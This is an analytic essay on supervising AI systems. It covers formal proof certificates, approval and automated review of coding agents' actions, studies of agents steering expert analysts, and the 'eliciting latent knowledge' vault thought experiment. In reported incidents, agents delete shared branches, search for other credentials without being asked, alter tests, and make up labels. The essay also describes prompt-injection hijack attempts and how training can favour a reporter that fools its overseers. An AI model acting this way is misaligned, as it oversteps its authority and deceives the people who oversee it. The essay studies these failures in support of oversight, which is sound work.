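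The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns how many edges a path between two corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, needs. Hirsch asked whether a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions always has a path of at most *n* − *d* edges between any two corners. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that needed about 5% more, so researchers turned to a weaker question, whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the distance for every polytope. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that no polynomial does. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration on the problem in 2010.

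Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, had not looked at the proof when she wrote, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Her trust seems well calibrated, because the certificate almost completely rules out a mistake in the reasoning, and a person who reads Lean can check the statement, which uses fairly elementary notions (corners, edges and paths).

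Results without a certificate need more caution. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete certificate. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, and Buzzard notes that none of them had Lean code. All three had the same sign error, so they amount to a single failure and are weaker evidence for certificates than three independent failures would be. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, reports OpenAI's own warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

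### Programs that arrive with a proof that they are safe

A proof can also justify letting a machine act. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described how a computer could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The computer's owner first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own part of the memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the receiving computer works out from the program's instructions what the proof must establish, and then checks the proof.

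The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the receiver only has to check it. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the receiver rejects the program, or it still fits and the altered program is also safe. The receiver doesn't need to trust the supplier or know its track record. For many years, the obstacle was the work needed to write the proofs.

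AI has greatly reduced that cost. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, feeding it huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to some of a library's functions. Claude turned these tests into formal statements and proved them in about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

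One such proof guarantees that a particular test program, built from a particular version of a library, will exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of its built-in checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds within a model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V processor.

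The proof is much stronger evidence than a clean test record. If a billion random inputs cause no crash, the 3/*n* rule puts the crash rate on random inputs below about three in a billion, but an attacker will look for an input that does cause one. The proof covers every possible input of up to 64 megabytes. Testing could never do that, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

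The guarantee does not cover functions the test never calls, the same library compiled for an Intel chip, or a real processor that behaves differently from the model. It also does not establish that the library computes the right thing. A function that misread every date in a file but always exited normally would pass, unless the test checked the dates. Starting from existing tests spared the team from writing thousands of specifications, but it means the proofs are only as thorough as the tests.

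### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless author might write it in Lean for all natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and Lean would accept a correct disproof of "Fermat's Last Theorem".

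At least nobody could prove this version, and the failure would send the author back to the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy gives no such warning. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a bank's software never pays out more than an account holds. She defines the new balance as *b* − *p*, where *b* is the old balance and *p* is the payment, and asks for a proof that the new balance is never negative:

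for all natural numbers *b* and *p*, *b* − *p* ≥ 0.

Lean accepts a one-line proof that an account's balance *b* minus a payment *p* is never negative. But natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, and 50 − 80 comes out as 0. The theorem is therefore true of every payment, including one of 80 from an account that holds 50, even if the software never checks the balance. Whoever specified the theorem should have asked for a proof that *p* ≤ *b* whenever the software makes a payment. No one could prove that about software that doesn't check the balance, so the fault would have come to light.

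The kernel worked correctly in both examples. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what its reader thinks. They therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if an AI writes all of it.

A two-line statement is easy to read, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is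 that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is a reasonable argument against some errors, because a wrong definition of one group would usually leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. It doesn't help against an error like the bank's, such as a definition of "simple group" that excludes the difficult cases.

A formal statement can also be correct but narrower than the claim people associate with it. Of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. In December 2026 Lean accepted an OpenAI proof that disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a single counterexample, a space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere but has a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What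 did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers go further than this and conclude that there are infinitely many such spaces.

Some of this checking can be shared. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a comparator confirmed that the theorem statement in Claude's formalisation matched the one already in Mathlib, so readers could rely on a definition that experts had already examined. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean results, meant to make clear which ones prove what their authors claim.

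### What mathematicians want besides a certificate

A true theorem may matter less in practice than its subject suggests. The Hirsch problem interested people because the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the disproof because the smallest shape it constructs has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex programs use tricks that the corner-to-corner picture leaves out. Nobody could learn this from the certificate, so judging practical relevance takes someone who knows how the theorem relates to the software.

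Mathematicians lose something when they can't understand a proof, because they use the ideas in one proof to attack the next problem. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, read a paper that an OpenAI model had written on a problem in his field. He complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it spent pages on routine setup and introduced its crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. The accompanying Lean proof gave him no understanding either.

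Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, argues by contrast that formalising mathematics makes people understand it better (*Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and Yuen can both be right, because a person who formalises a proof has to work through every definition, while one who receives 13 million finished lines does not. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are sympathetic to a large, coordinated effort but fear that a badly run rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

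AI companies have partly accepted the point. Anthropic writes that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow. OpenAI called its local smoothing manuscript and two others "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. One of the three disproves the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Hundreds of papers depend on this hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed it, are helping to lead the study of the disproof. Kalai reports that a colleague is planning an online seminar on the Hirsch result.

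A conference could also require authors to explain their papers, for example on video. That would test whether at least one human can explain the result, which no kernel can check. An author could still read out an AI-written script, so live questions would be a better test, though hard for a large conference to arrange. Either rule would at least make authors answer personally for work they may not have done themselves.

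### Why most decisions come without a certificate

Supervisors can rarely demand a proof that a machine's choice is right, because a proof needs a formal statement of what counts as right, and people seldom have one. For example, nobody can define a tumour as a pattern of pixels precisely enough for a proof checker to check whether a mammogram contains one.

Even with good definitions, the machine's information may not be enough to determine the answer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to know whether the track on the screen was a missile, and the radar data were compatible with both answers. A five-year cancer risk depends on events that have not happened yet. In such cases a proof can only show that a conclusion follows from assumptions about the world, and those assumptions still need ordinary evidence. If ten independent assumptions are each 99% likely to be true, there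 is only about a 90% chance that all of them are, however rigorous the reasoning.

In Go, the claim that a move wins is exact and every relevant fact is on the board, but a proof would have to cover every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. This is hopeless for most mid-game positions, so players have to rely on the program's estimates and its record.

Engineers can still prove part of a system correct. They could prove, for instance, that two collision-avoidance computers which have exchanged messages never tell both crews to climb. Such a proof would rule out one source of error but not others, such as a broken transponder or a pilot who follows the air traffic controller instead. AI researchers have proposed debates between systems and other ways to make answers easier to check when no formal proof is available, but none offers the near-certainty of a proof checker's kernel.

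## AI agents working under human approval

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, and usually no formal statement defines what an agent may do while writing it, so a person has to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 31% of software developers in a large 2025 survey said they used AI agents, as did 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. A coding agent reads and runs far more in an hour than its user can check, which makes supervision difficult even in software, where anyone can run a program and see whether it works.

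### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files, search the web or run commands on the user's computer. The user describes a task, and the model replies with its first tool call, perhaps a search for every file that mentions a certain function. The program around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then makes another call, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or stops to ask a question, or until the user interrupts it.

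A turn is one stretch of work by an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). But the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

A competent programmer could follow almost any single step an agent takes, but there are too many steps to follow them all. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose code changes in a typical week had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes earlier research in which developers found generated code difficult to review and often relied on test results instead. Passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because tests cover only what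 their author thought of, and an agent may change the tests as well as the code.

Only the user knows what they meant by an instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's own log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent failed to log in to a service and, without asking, began searching the computer for other credentials, which could have been meant for a different task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

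### Approval, interruption and automated review

Users can supervise a coding agent in three main ways. They can approve each action before it happens, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They can let the agent run freely and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Or they can leave approval to a second AI model, which reviews each action and blocks the dangerous ones.

Anthropic calls its version of automated review "auto mode". The agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without review, because users can undo those edits. Every other action goes to the reviewing model, which first makes a quick decision to allow or block it. If the quick decision is to block, the model reviews the action at greater length before making a final decision. In a sample of ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions, and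 the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The engineers withheld the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. This worked better in tests than showing the reviewer everything, but the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the name of the job it is about to cancel, or invented it.

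The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. An attentive user would probably have judged these cases correctly.

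### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that experienced users turned on full automatic approval more often than newer users and also interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%.

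According to Anthropic, users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If this is right, trust is fairly well calibrated, because people give more freedom to an agent they have found reliable but keep watching for failures.

There are several other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering an option they would have liked from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And the users who reach 750 sessions exclude anyone who gave up on the agent earlier, for example after losing a week's work to it in their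 twentieth session.

The rise in interruptions could be a side effect of the rise in automatic approval, since a person who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting. Suppose users interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when using automatic approval, and these habits never changed. If all sessions had the same number of turns, increasing the share of sessions with automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. Such a large difference in habits is possible but seems somewhat unlikely, so the habits themselves probably changed as well.

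The reasons for the interruptions, which Claude inferred from the sessions, also leave the question open. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections, as an alert supervisor would. But in 17% of cases users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% they had enough help to carry on alone.

The study measured how much freedom people gave the agent, but not whether that freedom was warranted. The closest evidence on that question comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Calibrated trust would produce this pattern, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users. On Anthropic's public programming interface, by contrast, a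 person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This may be unavoidable, because approving every step of a long task is impractical, but it means people are least involved in the work that is probably hardest to check afterwards.

The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It made 35% of its stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. These questions are valuable if they come at the right moments, but the study could not establish whether they did.

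### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

By August 2026 Anthropic had found that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate suggests that many users were clicking by reflex, but does not prove it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would accept 99.9% of prompts, so a 97% rate could even come from users who refuse too often.

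Many users took steps to avoid the permission prompts. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Half of command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands automatically. Many of those rules let the agent run any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice lets it do nearly anything.

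Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they want. A single command in the middle of a long task is harder to judge because its effect depends on the state of files and servers that the user may not have looked at for an hour. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to refine a request, so the 39% is not an error rate. A good plan does not guarantee good actions, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

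### The planted commands

To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

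The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published counts it is possible to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Putting these testers behind the automated reviewer as a second check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise.

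The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Boredom could explain the drop, which would be consistent with older research on vigilance. But testers who reached their fiftieth prompt quickly may never have read prompts carefully, so the figures may exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined.

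Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and wanted to make auto mode the default, which it did for most individual and team subscribers in the same month. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, and they may have assumed that a research vendor's test environment was safe. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably check commands more carefully. But that extra care would have to make a very large difference to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%, and the testers did know that someone was watching.

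The company's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the flagged sessions are not representative of all sessions.

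Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions and never succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the attack success rate below about 0.4%. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the bound is closer to 4%. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models without a reviewer.

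### What human approval is worth

The override condition shows roughly when it is worth having people approve commands. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones and needlessly refuse 3% of the rest. Out of a million commands, they stop 136 dangerous ones and refuse 29,970 harmless ones. Their review is then worthwhile only if a missed dangerous command does at least about 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

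That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If a needless refusal wastes a minute, 220 of them waste less than four hours, and losing a company's customer database does far more harm. But the condition leaves out the time spent reading prompts, which is longer. Reviewers would see about 7,400 prompts for each danger they stopped, which would take roughly ten hours at five seconds a prompt. Even so, inattentive approval is better than no check at all if a mistake could be ruinous.

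The better argument against human approval is that an automated reviewer seems to do the same job with much less disruption. If it catches 89% of dangerous commands and needlessly blocks 0.4% of safe ones, automated review is worthwhile once a missed danger is about 4.5 times as harmful as a needless block. These numbers are illustrative, partly because nobody has published how often real commands are dangerous. Users refuse 3% of prompts, and they must have had good reason to refuse some of those commands. The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's employees and an earlier version of the reviewer.

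An automated reviewer does not remove the problem of supervision, since its user cannot follow its decisions any better than the agent's. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Few people seem to review every action carefully, but for those who do, Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards when it first described the feature.

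### Mistakes that look like finished work

People reviewing an agent's commands look for dangerous actions, but many agent errors are harmless to run and simply incorrect, and people have trouble catching these too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a fault that passed all the available checks. Participants readily found the faults that caused visible failures. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, typically because they made general checks that could not have exposed the fault.

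In interviews before the experiment, regular users of AI described the same habit. One admitted to looking closely at an agent's work only when something had gone wrong. This is sensible if faults are usually obvious, but it misses the hidden errors that a supervisor is supposed to catch. A user who never finds those errors will also overestimate the agent.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists do a task of this kind while thinking aloud. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so they had to find a substitute.

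Left to itself, the agent used the other data to make up a label for who would leave. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would learn this rule and score above 90%, but the score wouldn't show whether it could predict real departures, because no information about them went into it. Of the 20 participants, 15 handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

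Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid result. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, which left them with a better understanding but less finished work. Participants had half an hour for a task that job applicants had been given days to complete. Ma and colleagues chose the task because the agent gets it wrong by default. Because the study had only 20 participants, they treat their findings as hypotheses to test.

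Higher trust in the agent was associated with more confidence, more satisfaction and less mental effort, but not with better work. People's stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how involved they stayed. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of AI system. In 79% of the trials in which participants reported high trust, they still chose to check the AI's work or to do without it. An organisation will therefore learn little about how its staff supervise agents by asking how much they trust the agents.

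### When neither answer is wrong

The professionals in that study could have recognised the flaw, and the researchers could count those who did. But much expert work consists of choosing between two defensible options, so nobody can score reliance as right or wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper Anthropic released in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured an agent's influence on such choices by randomly assigning which option it would favour. If the agent had no influence, people would agree with it half the time.

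Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it, and the board wanted to see a gain in productivity of around 3–4%. On the way there they faced four decisions:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
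| Method of comparison | Change before and after farms enrolled | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
| Farms that count | Those enrolled | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production |

Any of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points (新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026), so together they could decide whether the programme passed the board's test. For each decision, a coin flip decided which side the agent took. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

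The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. One simple reading is that the agent determined about 72% of the decisions and the other 28% split evenly by chance between agreeing and disagreeing with it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a position switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. This was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. Research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

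A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent preferred. Its effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the agent could affect the outcome without arguing for it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

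Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read these reports would have taken them for independent expert judgments. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had chosen. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

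The agent argued for one side without deceiving anyone, but it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. In 77% of decisions it stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of the analysts probably had no view to begin with. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, and following a well-argued suggestion is reasonable when both options are sound. The agent's hidden instructions to take a side probably made its influence stronger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started.

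Agents favor some options even when they aren't assigned a side. In a check with no assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A hundred analysts who consult the same model could therefore appear to confirm one another's conclusion when they have all followed the model's default.

By the usual standard of accuracy, the analysts who used the agent did better than the eleven who chose to work without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The analysts using the agent were also faster, with a median of 65 minutes against 90. Because the analysts chose how to work, some of the difference may come from who they were, and the 55% represents only six people. Still, the agent probably prevented real mistakes. A supervisor who notices this will rightly trust the agent more on technical matters,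 and may then extend the same trust to questions that have no technical answer.

KIberblick points out that a review for errors will not find this kind of influence, because the analysis contains none. The researchers suggest that agents could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Having the user answer first should suit experts fairly well.

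### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Anthropic's figures show attention falling within a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the damage lasts beyond the session, and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents. A user who mostly approves harmless actions stops looking closely and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge the work. Because agents do many kinds of work at once, users can lose more skills, and people who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill.

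Human approval can also distort how companies train agents. Developers often treat approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans over correct work. The next version of the agent will then be harder to supervise, without anyone intending it. No study has yet observed this whole cycle. Developers who score their agents on tests with known answers have some protection from it.

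The evidence that using agents erodes skill is suggestive at best. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports, like that of the participant in Dissanayake's interviews who felt their coding skills were "getting rusty". *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a more direct experiment. Programmers with an agent did better on a first task but understood the code less well, and they lost most of their advantage when they had to extend it without the agent. However, they had missed a chance to learn that particular code, which isn't the same as losing the ability to program.

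One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise it, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems grow more reliable. They answer that perfect reliability is unrealistic, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If automated reviewers keep improving, people may no longer need to be able to spot a dangerous command, just as most programmers don't need to read machine code. They would still need to know what they want and which mistakes they cannot accept, because no reviewer can decide that for them.

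Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some protect skill, such as having people regularly work without AI and rotating them between tasks. Others save people's attention for the decisions that need it, by deciding in advance what an agent may do alone or by showing related changes together. Here they are closer to Anthropic than their title suggests, because Anthropic also thinks that making people approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anything safer, and that people's ability to step in matters more.

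One proposal is for employers to occasionally plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and measure how many their supervisors catch at work. Employers have mostly lacked such a measurement. Anthropic planted errors for its testers, but a company could do it with its own staff on their own projects, and order a break or retraining for people who miss too many. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the results to rate staff. The measurement would also depend on which errors are planted, because a supervisor who learns to spot an obviously destructive command may still accept a productivity measure that the agent suggested first.

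## Proposals for supervising AI whose evidence the supervisor cannot see

Anthropic planted the dangerous commands itself, so it could count how many testers approved one. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry about systems whose bad choices nobody could identify even afterwards. Many hope to get the system to report the facts its supervisor cannot see. But people train such a system by rewarding good answers, and they can only reward answers that look good to them.

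### Rewarding answers that look right

A model that learns to predict things people can check often has to work out things they cannot check. Suppose a company trains a model to forecast the company's accounts. If a bookkeeper is hiding a theft, an accurate model may have to keep track of the theft, because it affects what the bookkeeper will write next. The company can score each forecast when the accounts appear, but it cannot score the model's answer to "Is anyone stealing?" unless an auditor finds out.

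The company could ask its staff to rate the model's answers to such questions. Staff would give high ratings to true answers when they know the truth, and otherwise to answers they find believable. A model that always gives the most believable answer would therefore score at least as well as a truthful one on every question, and better whenever the truth sounds wrong to the staff. Pilots could not check the information behind a TCAS advisory either, but nobody had trained TCAS to issue advisories that pilots would find convincing.

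### A vault with a tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by operating the vault's many sensors and machines, while the owner watches through a camera. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions whose footage they will rate highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

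Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens. The AI can choose one of these without intending to deceive anyone, because the search picks whatever rates best. Suppose that 50 out of a million sequences produce perfect footage, 10 by protecting the diamond and 40 by fooling the camera. Only one sequence in 25,000 then fools the camera, but a search that picks at random among the 50 best has an 80% chance of choosing one that does.

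Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras sensible but insufficient, because a clever enough plan might fool every camera, and the owner would still have an AI that searches for ways to fool its sensors.

However, to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses but does not output. They want to train an extra component, the reporter, that would read the predictor's calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The owner could then learn that a theft had happened without understanding how it worked.

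### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. But this training could produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer instead. Here is how each would answer the question about the diamond:

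| Case | Truth | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | In the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | Gone | No | No | No |
| Training case that a person labels wrongly | Gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undetectable theft after training | Gone | None | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only quiet nights and clumsy thefts, both reporters answer correctly every time, and a million more examples of the same kinds would not distinguish them. But if people mislabel 20 hidden thefts in a set of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 9,980 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000, so training favours the human simulator.

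Training could still produce the direct translator, for example because it is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they reject a method if they can describe even one possible case where it would produce the wrong reporter. Many methods that fail this test might work on most real systems. They are this strict because a method that works on today's AI could break down quickly, and with little warning, once AI outsmarts people. The vault's owner would get no warning from a track record, since a human simulator's answers look right both before and after the first undetectable theft.

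### A fix and the case that defeats it

One proposed fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage herself. Suppose humans could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer answers wrongly and is penalized, while the direct translator answers correctly.

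The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. The reporter recognises every trick a human operator could invent, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. Later the AI finds a way to corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough human observer would miss this, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

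The fix still helps, because it limits unreported thefts to those that humans cannot understand. But the owner wanted a reporter because of those thefts.

AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, even if the assistants were perfectly honest. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take much more computing power to train than one that only predicts the shape. Grandmasters learned only a few concepts from AlphaZero, which also suggests that teaching people what a network has learned is slow.

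In 2021 Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, or would at least know why the problem was hard. Most of the experiments described below have the more modest goal of helping a supervisor with particular models on particular tasks.

### Debate before a judge who has not read the story

In the 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to win debates in which they argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when the opponent knows as much as the liar.

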